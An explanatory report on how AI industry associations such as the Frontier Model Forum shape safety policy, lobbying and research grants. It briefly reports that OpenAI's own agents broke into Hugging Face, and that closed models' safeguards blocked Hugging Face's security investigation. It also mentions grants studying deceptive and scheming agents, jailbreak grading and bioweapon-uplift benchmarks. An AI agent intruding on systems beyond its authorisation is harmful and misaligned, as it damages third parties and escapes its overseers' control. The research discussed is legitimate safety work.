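# How AI industry associations influence safety research funding and policy

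## The associations that speak for AI developers

An AI industry association is a body that companies fund and govern to pursue shared aims. Some are general technology trade groups that lobbied on privacy, tax and copyright long before they lobbied on AI. Others date from 2023 or later and deal only with AI. Between them, they fund some outside safety research, write definitions and tests that other organisations adopt, sit on the committees that draft technical standards, and press legislators to pass, amend or drop bills. Companies and executives also pool money for elections through super PACs (political funds that may raise and spend without limit). In September 2026 the press reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body to police themselves, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

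Safety researchers study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. The companies that build the newest models control much of what these researchers need, including access to the models and knowledge of what they can do. Governments depend on the same companies for that knowledge. The associations that represent them are therefore both a source of expertise and an interested party, and most disagreement about the associations is about which role prevails.

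### Trade groups that lobby

Nine general trade groups are repeatedly involved in disputes over AI bills. Six work mainly in Washington: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), BSA (which represents makers of business software), NetChoice (which also sues states over their internet laws), Chamber of Progress (which pitches itself to the centre-left) and the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from every sector. TechNet lobbies in state capitals as well as in Congress. Tech:NYC represents technology firms in New York. DigitalEurope, whose members include both national trade associations and individual companies, represents the industry in Brussels.

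In 2025 CCIA and Tech:NYC urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, arguing that it could hamper innovation and fragment regulation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed those letters under Google and Meta, which have ties to both groups, in a July 2025 comparison of seven developers. The letters are fair evidence of where the companies' money goes, but weaker evidence of what either company wanted. A trade group's letter gives a position its members could accept, and an outsider cannot tell from it which members pushed for that position and which merely didn't object. A member can also have a bill opposed without signing anything itself.

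Much of this state-level work is tied to preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would, for three years, displace state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and their general privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws would stand. A group that fails to block a state law could therefore still see Congress displace it. Among the companies themselves, Google, Meta and OpenAI supported preemption in 2025 and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

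### The Frontier Model Forum

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the main safety body of the largest developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*), and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Member fees fund the FMF, and a board of member representatives oversees it. It works on severe risks to public safety, mainly biological, chemical, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. It also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropists paid for.

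A company must build or deploy frontier models to join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). For this purpose, the FMF counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of dangerous capability, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model can therefore qualify without beating rivals released in the past year, and the FMF says it made the definition loose on purpose to let in more companies. Laws usually define frontier models differently, often by the amount of computation used to train them.

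The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) requires more than capability from applicants, according to its *Membership* page. They must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. They must also show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release and that they support outside evaluations, and commit to funding the FMF's safety work for at least three years. None of the six members is a Chinese or European developer, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, is not a member.

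Meta was a member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) as of June 2026 and probably still is, though some recent coverage omits its name. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), from December 2025, lists Meta's director of AI policy and governance on the board. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the testimony that FMF executive director Chris Meserole gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on June 4, 2026, names Meta among six member firms. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), a November 2026 report on a new FMF publication, mentions only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but as the FMF's founders rather than its current members.

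The November publication is a scale for grading jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The FMF wants security teams at different companies to use the same scale, though it advises against relying on version 1.0 while it collects comments. The FMF wrote the scale but nobody enforces it, so it falls short of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules, with or without a government supervisor.

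### Open-model alliances, technical consortia and mixed bodies

A second group of associations formed around open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, whose developers also disclose the software and development process so that others can reproduce the model.

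IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open development. It also lobbies, and sent New York's leaders a letter opposing the RAISE Act. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia formed a second coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build and share open security tools. Nvidia cited a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, which OpenAI had disclosed was carried out by its own agents. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, lists the alliance's founders, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them.

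Besides its technical work, the alliance wants governments to invest with companies in shared open infrastructure and regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. Days earlier, Nvidia and 24 other companies had signed a letter supporting open weights while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted the same three absentees. Meta signed the letter but did not join the alliance at its founding, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's New AI Security Alliance Unites Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in promoting open models because any organisation that runs one on its own hardware might buy its chips.

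Technical consortia mostly stay away from legislation. MLCommons, whose members come from companies and universities, maintains benchmarks for AI hardware and software and has added tests of model safety. The Linux Foundation hosts open-source projects that competing firms develop together. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), or CoSAI, writes security guidance under OASIS Open, a standards consortium, and has more than 40 partner organisations. Such work can still reach the law indirectly, because official standards bodies later ratify some OASIS standards, and some become part of government purchasing rules.

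Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members also include universities, charities and news organisations. Its guidance therefore carries the names of groups that often criticise the industry, which gives it credibility that a trade group's paper lacks.

The table gives the large developers that belong to six of these bodies, with the date of the evidence.

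| Body | Kind | Large developers in it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (full list) | June 2026, Meserole |
| CCIA | Trade group | Amazon, Google, Meta | 2025, Future of Life Institute for Google and Meta |
| Tech:NYC | Trade group | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 2025, Future of Life Institute for Google and Meta |
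| AI Alliance | Open-model alliance | IBM, Meta | 2025, Future of Life Institute for Meta |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Technical consortium | Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia (top tier of sponsors only) | February 2026, Coalition for Secure AI |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Open-model alliance | IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX (founders) | July 2026, Raj |

Microsoft's position is the oddest. It is a member of the FMF, whose director, Meserole, warned Congress about "adversarial distillation", the large-scale training of one model on another's outputs against the provider's terms. Meserole testified that when developers openly release models made this way, malicious actors gain the capabilities without the safeguards. Microsoft is also a founder of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues that blanket restrictions on open models weaken defenders. The two positions are compatible on paper,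 because one concerns copied models and the other concerns blanket restrictions. But they point in different directions for a legislator deciding whether to ban Chinese open models, so the industry may not have a single position on questions like this.

### Legal forms in the United States

An association's tax status partly determines what it may do and how much the public can learn about it. Most trade groups are business leagues under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code. A business league must serve a whole line of business and may not distribute profits. It may lobby without limit on matters that concern its members, and may take part in election campaigns if that is not its main activity. Members can deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share that goes to lobbying or politics. The league files a public annual return listing its income, spending, directors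 and top salaries, but it need not reveal what each member paid.

A charity under section 501(c)(3), such as the Partnership on AI, faces tighter limits. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in exchange the charity may not support or oppose any candidate and may devote only an insubstantial part of its activity to lobbying. It can choose to follow a fixed cap on lobbying spending instead of the "insubstantial part" test. Its annual return is also public, though most charities may withhold donors' names.

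Political committees exist to influence elections. Those active in federal races must report their income and spending to the Federal Election Commission and name every donor who gives more than $200 in a year. This makes their funders easier to identify than those of the other two forms, unless a donor is another organisation that keeps its own donors private.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, any organisation whose in-house lobbying passes a set threshold must report to Congress each quarter, whatever its tax status. The organisation must disclose how much it spent on lobbying and which subjects it lobbied on, but not which side it took.

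The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a 501(c)(6), so the law allows it to lobby, but its own policy is not to. That policy is narrower than it may sound. The FMF's *Publications* page lists five comments to federal bodies and the testimony of June 2026, along with 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 excludes both congressional testimony and written comments in a public proceeding from its definition of a lobbying contact. An organisation can therefore make many recommendations to officials in these ways and still accurately say that it does not lobby.

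### Capture and information

Critics of these associations usually use the term regulatory capture, which means that an industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. The idea comes mostly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. An industry that asks for rules can therefore be as suspect as one that fights them. But capture is hard to prove under this definition. Besides showing that an association got the policy it asked for, critics must show that the policy is worse for the public and that officials would have chosen differently without the industry's pressure.

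The opposing view is that officials need the associations' help. Legislators have small staffs and hundreds of subjects to cover, and few can judge what a new model is capable of. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed in 2006 that lobbying works largely as a subsidy, in which groups give legislators who already share their aims the facts, drafting and labour to pursue them. On this account, excluding the associations would leave policy less informed and no more public-spirited. The subsidy still favours the groups with the most money, because they can give the most help.

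The FMF's testimony supports both readings. Meserole told the subcommittee that the hacking abilities of the latest models continued a long trend and should have surprised nobody. He pointed to an early 2025 forecast that scores on the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified would climb from about 60% to 87% within a year; the leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%. This information is useful to legislators, and anyone can check it against the published forecast. He also said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but then advised policymakers to strengthen the existing voluntary channels for sharing information about AI threats instead of creating new ones. The advice may well be sound, since new institutions take years to build, but it also favours arrangements in which the FMF's members decide what to share. The subcommittee would need to know how well the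 existing channels work to judge the advice, and the FMF's own channel is private.

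## How competing companies reach a joint position

The companies in these associations compete with one another, and a rule that is expensive for one may barely affect another. They therefore have to negotiate the association's position, and the result depends on who can join, who pays and who can block a decision.

### Why rivals share the cost

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest is not enough to make firms act on it. If a trade group persuades Congress to drop a costly rule, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and in a large group the lobbying may never happen.

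Companies cooperate more easily in small groups. Olson's encyclopedia article *collective action* (2008) explains that each of ten identical firms gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever it does for the group. By the same arithmetic, one of six identical firms would pay for a $1 million campaign alone only if the campaign were worth more than $6 million to the industry, while one of a thousand would need it to be worth more than $1 billion. Firms in a small group also notice when a rival stops contributing, so they can bargain over how much each contributes.

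Companies rarely share the cost of lobbying equally. The firm with the most at stake may pay for lobbying because it would benefit even if no one else contributed, and the others then benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He cited an estimate that about 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half its money.

Associations can also offer benefits that only contributors receive, which Olson called selective incentives. The trade associations of his day supplied statistics, credit references and technical advice. The closest equivalent at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a March 2025 agreement among members to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Developers outside the FMF cannot count on receiving this information.

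Members also get political cover, which can matter even to a company that could afford to lobby alone. A legislator or customer who dislikes a trade group's letter sees the group's name on it and blames the group first. Many associations also guard their membership lists closely, as Egerod, Libgober and Thieme note in *Who Governs the Business Association?* (2026), a draft study of American trade groups.

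The largest companies often lobby alone. Bombardini and Trebbi (2009), in *Competition and Political Organization*, compared spending on trade-policy lobbying across US industries. Firms in concentrated industries with distinct products lobbied more on their own and relied less on a common association than firms in industries with many competitors and similar products. Frontier AI looks more like the concentrated industries. Olson's theory explains why a handful of developers can organise easily, but each is also big enough to lobby without the others, especially for something that helps only itself. An association's positions therefore cover only part of what its members ask of government.

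### Inside the Frontier Model Forum

With six members, the FMF is a small group in Olson's sense, and its admission rules keep it small. Members must also take part in its workshops and activities. The three-year funding commitment makes it harder for a company to join for publicity and leave when the work becomes inconvenient.

Each company has one seat on the operating board. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report*, four of the six seats belong to people who work on policy or public affairs:

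- Anthropic's head of global affairs
- Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs
- Meta's director of AI policy and governance
- OpenAI's head of national security policy

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon's cloud business hold their companies' seats. Technical staff contribute through working groups, such as one on biosafety that also includes outside experts. But most of the people who oversee the FMF are employed to advance their own company's position with governments. That is normal for a trade body, and it is a reason to read the FMF's advice as coming from the companies.

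The FMF reported operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Because member fees fund it, equal shares in 2025 would have come to about $500,000 per company. The annual report does not give the actual fees, so the larger members may pay more. It breaks down spending only by percentage:

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 55% | 61% |
| Administration | 42% | 35% |
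| Development | 3% | 4% |

The report's layout leaves some doubt about which column belongs to which year, but the order of the figures suggests that the share for programmes rose.

These sums are trivial for companies spending heavily on data centres, so unpaid fees are unlikely to be the FMF's main problem. Telling rivals about a flaw in its model, or accepting a rule that delays a product, hurts a company far more. Neither the annual report nor the membership page gives a voting rule, so it is unclear how the board decides such matters. The voting rule can change the outcome even when every member's views stay the same.

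### An illustration: six members with a veto

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe the FMF's members. Suppose six companies are negotiating how strict a joint safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10. Their preferred levels are 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Each company accepts a proposal if it is at least as close to its preferred level as the outcome without a deal, and can veto it otherwise.

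| Member's preference | Accepts if the alternative is no rule (0) | Accepts if the alternative is a law at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 9 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 9 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 1 to 9 |
| 6 | 0 to 10 | 3 to 9 |
| 7 | 0 to 10 | 5 to 9 |
| 8 | 0 to 10 | 7 to 9 |
| **All six** | **0 to 4** | **7 to 9** |

If the alternative is no rule, the member that prefers a 2 vetoes anything above 4, because having no rule is only two points from its preference. The median preference is 5.5, and the other five members would all accept a 6.

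If the alternative is a law at 9, only positions between 7 and 9 can pass. The strictest member now has the most bargaining power. It prefers 8, so it would rather have the law than anything below 7, and it vetoes those positions. The most reluctant member accepts 7 because the law would be worse. The members' views on safety haven't changed, but the weakest rule that can pass under threat of the law is much stricter than the strictest rule that can pass without it. Five of the six members like 7 best within the range, so the companies will probably settle there, two points below the law.

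The threat of a law can push companies to agree even if the law isn't certain to pass. Suppose it has a 50% chance of passing if the companies fail to agree, and none if they do. Every member's preference lies between 0 and 9, so its distances from the two possible outcomes, 0 and 9, always add up to 9 and average 4.5. Each member then accepts anything within 4.5 points of its preference. All six accept anything from 3.5 to 6.5, so they can now agree on the median of 5.5. This only works if the companies believe their rule will stop the law, because they gain nothing by agreeing if it will pass regardless.

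A moderate law leads to deadlock instead. If the alternative is a law at 5, the members at 2 and 3 veto anything stricter and the members at 6, 7 and 8 veto anything weaker, so the six can agree only on the law itself. The same happens with any law between 2 and 8. An association that works this way would campaign against very strict bills but say little about moderate ones.

The example implies that companies will accept the strictest voluntary rules when a strict law is likely and they think self-regulation can prevent it. Without that threat, they will agree only to what the least willing member accepts. The White House accord of September 2026 is consistent with this second case. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for leading firms to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta had played down the danger, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*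 (2026). Earlier on the day of the signing, President Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development. The companies agreed to voluntary internal and external reviews, and later set dates for hiring auditors and adopting minimum internal standards, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is weak evidence, though, because it also had to suit a president who opposed limits, so the companies' differences may have had little to do with how mild it was.

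### Where associations depart from unanimity

Egerod and colleagues think political scientists have often assumed that trade groups act only when nearly all their members agree, and have paid too little attention to the exceptions. They collected data on 2,532 American business associations and examined the voting rules of some of them. Most of those give members fairly equal votes, while others weight votes by what members contribute or let the board choose its own successors. Many associations charge dues in tiers, so a few large firms supply much of the money. Larger and more politically active firms are also over-represented on boards.

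Who sits on the board can change what an association does. Egerod and colleagues found that associations became more likely to lobby when firms that lobby joined their boards, but only where a few members dominated governance. A member's financial contributions can also give it something close to a veto, without a formal right to one, because the other members know it could stop paying.

Some AI industry bodies also have membership tiers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a consortium that develops open standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), had 146 members in February 2026, at levels such as Gold and Silver. A manager from Amazon's cloud business chairs its governing board. Members in higher tiers of such consortia often have more say in decisions, but a tier's name alone does not prove that they do.

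An association can also expel members who disagree. In December 2017, as Egerod and colleagues recount, the Financial Services Roundtable, a lobby for large American financial firms, decided to keep only Visa, Mastercard and banks with assets of at least $25 billion. That forced out 37 firms at about two months' notice, including State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's chairman. Some members had felt that the group had lost focus by admitting too many kinds of firm. In the illustration, expelling the members at 2 and 3 would let the other four agree on any strictness up to 10, even if no law were expected.

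Members who want to go further can instead set up a smaller body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the FMF's six members, are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. With three companies instead of six, fewer members can veto a position. It is not publicly known whether the other three were reluctant, and the founders may have just wanted to move faster.

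### When a company and its association disagree

A company can sincerely hold one view while its trade group honestly argues for another. In the illustration, the member at 7 can publicly call for a rule of 7 while its association, with no law in place, still offers nothing above 4. The company may stay because the group represents it well on tax or privacy, and it would lose that help if it left over a single AI bill.

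An insincere company can use the same arrangement to support regulation in its own name, leave the opposition to a group it helps fund, and say if challenged that it doesn't control the group. Outsiders would find it easier to tell sincere companies from insincere ones if they knew whether a company had publicly disowned the group's position, voted against it or withheld its dues. A company that pays a large share of the group's budget and sits on its board has a weaker excuse than one of several hundred ordinary members.

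An association can also handle disagreement by taking no position. When the FMF's members split over federal preemption in 2025, the group did not have to choose a side because it had a policy of not lobbying. This helps rivals keep cooperating on safety, but it leaves the contested questions to each company and its other trade groups.

### Why users of AI now organise separately

Businesses that use AI far outnumber those that build frontier models, and most have only a small stake in any one AI rule. Olson's theory predicts that such a group will organise late, if at all, and that a few very large firms will carry the cost.

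In June 2025, nearly two years after the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was founded, eight companies that build AI into their own products or services, including Salesforce, Atlassian and Docusign, launched the AI Integrators Council (Axios, 2025). In August 2026, *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, was trying to unite large companies around a common approach to AI risk. FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’*, citing Reuters and its unnamed sources, reported that he had personally asked the heads of big banks and IT firms to join an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which would advise the Trump administration.

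America's AI Deployer Council followed on November 19, 2026. Its seven members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. In an open letter, they complain that corporate America has "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy, according to *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026).

The council's complaints show why a developers' association would represent these firms badly. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI companies must report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses that run their models, even though those businesses have to manage the resulting risks. Developers have little reason to lobby for a new duty to tell them. Bailey also worried about a "kill switch", the abrupt withdrawal of a model after a safety incident. This might protect the public but create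 new hazards at an airline or bank that had built the model into critical systems. So the council may want stricter disclosure rules than developers do, and more caution about shutdowns than some safety advocates do.

Users could press these points inside a broader association. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives from many industries, includes some of the largest developers and users of AI. But a group with such different interests will agree more easily on general principles than on who must report what to whom. In the illustration, the strictest rule that can pass without a law would fall from 4 to 2 if a seventh member that prefers a strictness of 1 joined. Users and developers still cooperate where their aims overlap. JPMorgan Chase, for example, is also a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation, where both sides want AI agents from different suppliers to work together.

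The council's seven large members will not necessarily represent smaller users. A small manufacturer that pays no dues would still benefit from a right to incident reports. But it might be unable to afford the backup systems or legal staff that a large bank already has, and it has no seat from which to object if the council agrees to rules that assume both.

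## Grants for outside safety research

Rival developers can agree to fund research more easily than they can agree on a rule, because a grant doesn't delay their products and leaves them free to dispute the results. The best-documented joint effort is the AI Safety Fund (AISF), which the FMF's four founding companies and several philanthropists launched in October 2023. It has awarded about $9.2 million in two rounds.

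### The launch and the first grants

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into the AI Safety Fund, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Together they committed more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The forum's annual report later put the fund at $12 million. Neither document lists individual contributions, so the companies' share is unclear from them. Schmidt and Tallinn also had a financial tie to one of the companies, Anthropic, in which both invested in 2021.

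The FMF decided before anyone applied that most of the fund's money would go to new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, including red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a system. The companies had promised the White House earlier in 2023 that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their models, and the FMF presented the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

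The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that worked on subjects such as climate, food and public health, ran the fund. An advisory committee of outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with grant-making experience supported it. Meridian also planned to draw on the technical knowledge of the FMF's members, according to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The companies could therefore influence the grants even under an outside administrator, though it is unclear whether their experts judged individual proposals.

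For its first round of grants, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, the fund also restricted the money to research on models that developers had already deployed. This was practical, since outsiders can rarely get access to an unreleased model. But it meant that grantees could find a danger only after the public had access to the model, although a developer could later run the same tests on its next model before release.

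Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive AI behaviour. The round has no meaningful success rate because there was no open call.

### The open calls of 2024

The AI Safety Fund opened to all applicants in November 2024. Its *RFP* (2024), or request for proposals, on biosecurity listed six example subjects. Several concerned how a model could help an attacker, for example to hide purchases of materials from the authorities, get hold of dangerous viruses or fix a failed experiment. Others concerned defences, including ways to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and safeguards that users cannot easily remove from open-weight models.

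A parallel *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for realistic tests of hacking ability, forecasts of how AI would change attacks, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. In December the fund added an *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which covered ways to verify an agent's identity, detect unexpected behaviour, oversee agents at scale and authenticate AI-generated media.

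The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project and aimed to fund eight to ten projects. The agents call set a maximum of $500,000. All projects had to finish within a year, which suits building a benchmark better than studying a problem over several generations of models. Evaluators would judge proposals on criteria including practical impact, feasibility, ethics and the team's record. Applicants also had to explain how other researchers would check their findings. With an applicant's permission, the fund could share a strong proposal with other philanthropists, who might support a project it had rejected.

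The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls required a focus on frontier models and linked to the FMF's definition of the term, so an industry association's definition helped determine which research was eligible. The biosecurity call also allowed work on specialised tools for biological design.

According to all three calls, the fund was independent of its funders, and critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. This protects an applicant who has publicly attacked OpenAI, for example, but it does less for one who wants to study OpenAI's conduct, because the calls were for technical research on models.

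### Meridian's closure and the second round

The fund lost its administrator before announcing any winners. Meridian Institute (2025) announced on May 12, 2025 that it would close, though the FMF dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a shrinking supply of work and a poor funding climate for American non-profits, and its notice did not mention the AI fund. The change of management therefore seems to have resulted from Meridian's financial problems, and there is no sign that the companies pushed Meridian out.

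The FMF took over and made the awards in November 2025, about ten months after applications closed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* followed in December. It named 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals:

| Grantee | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming by AI agents that work without access to a model's internals |
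| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of "protein mimetic" biological threats |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Decentralised oversight of networks of agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments |
| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools |
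| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and human uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |

The success rate was therefore below 11%. The grants totalled more than $5.2 million and averaged about $473,000, roughly 40% more than the first-round average. Four of the recipients are universities. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had already received money from the fund, so nearly a fifth of the second round's grants went to previous recipients. Repeat funding is a sensible reward for good work, but it also gives grantees a reason to stay on good terms with the funder. The FMF listed synthetic content among the round's subjects,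 but the term does not appear in any of the project titles.

A one-year project that began in November 2025 would end two years after the fund published its first open calls. Meridian's collapse probably explains part of the delay. The researchers will have studied different models from those the calls were written for.

The two rounds leave up to $2.8 million of the $12 million. The balance is probably lower, because more than $10 million has already been allocated, according to the annual report of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The money allocated outside the two rounds may include running costs or smaller grants. The FMF plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". Its *AI Safety Fund* page lists no further round.

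### The Virology Capabilities Test

The FMF's annual report details the work of two grantees. One is SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit that created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its collaborators came from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

The test measures whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a virology experiment. Scientists learn this mostly through lab work, so a model that knows only what is in textbooks should struggle. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images. The questions cover dual-use methods, which serve both medical research and weapons work, but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

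TIME's *NEW LAB PARTNER* gives the scores below for the experts and the two named models, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the rest.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Virologists with doctorates, in their own areas of expertise | 22.1% |
| Novices helped by language models | 28% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% |
| The latest models in early 2026 | 55–61% |

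The experts' low average score partly reflects the test's design, because SecureBio's team set out to write extremely difficult questions. The experts also worked alone, and teams of the best virologists do about as well as the newest models, according to Hindustan Times. The result for novices suggests that people miss much of a model's knowledge when they have to ask the right question and recognise the right answer, although the novices may also have used weaker models than those in the last row.

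Developers outside the FMF also use the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that lists the VCT among its biological benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full test of 279 questions, 172 of which need images. It used only the other 107, on which experts scored 21.1%. Reports give different totals for the test, possibly because they used different versions, so their scores are not always comparable.

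OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that results from tests such as the VCT influenced these decisions. If so, a grant fund worth a few million dollars helped change how the largest developers release their products.

A high score does not by itself show real danger. Active Site, another non-profit, gave 153 people with minimal experience of biology laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Some could use AI models, while the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it, and the models did not significantly improve performance. One author said the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers. The study came out in February 2026, so it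 does not cover models released since, and a test with so few successes could easily miss a modest benefit.

The FMF may have helped pay for this trial. In June 2025 it announced that it and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit working on pandemic prevention, were funding a large laboratory study with the same basic design, separately from the AISF's benchmarks. If that study is this trial, the FMF has funded both the most alarming biological benchmark and the strongest evidence that such benchmarks overstate the risk from novices.

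### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a research company, used its first grant to do something similar for bacteria. It wanted to cover every step from planning an attack to carrying it out, so that a developer could see where a model helped most. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure that links questions to the tasks an attacker would face.

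The team then collected more than 7,000 candidate questions from the web, red teaming and existing benchmarks. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how they removed duplicates, discarded questions whose answers would reveal little about uplift, and checked the quality of the rest. They kept 1,010.

The pilot study put these questions to one frontier model, and people graded its answers. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that the benchmark is a viable way to assess a model's biological risk quickly and to find where safeguards are most urgent. The designers were evaluating their own test on a single model, so the study shows that the method can be used but provides little evidence on whether its results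 predict real harm.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) called the framework an important step towards realistic threat scenarios. But it criticised the lack of an explicit scale for how far a misuse attempt has escalated, and used an older benchmark, WMDP, as the standard for its own comparison. The paper promoted a rival framework, which gave its authors a reason to stress the gaps. Still, there is much less public evidence of developers using the bacterial benchmark than the VCT. One likely reason is that the FMF made the VCT available to safety teams, regulators and academics in 2025, but held back the bacterial dataset to review whether publishing it would help attackers.

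### The size of the fund

The AISF awarded about $9.2 million in the 25 months between its launch and its second round, or roughly $4.4 million a year. One modest charitable programme, the Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, distributes a similar amount, $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000. Some philanthropic programmes are smaller. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reported just over $1 million for projects on frontier AI risks in six months.

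The largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), planned to spend about $40 million through a single call for technical safety research earlier that year. This is more than three times all the money the AISF has ever had.

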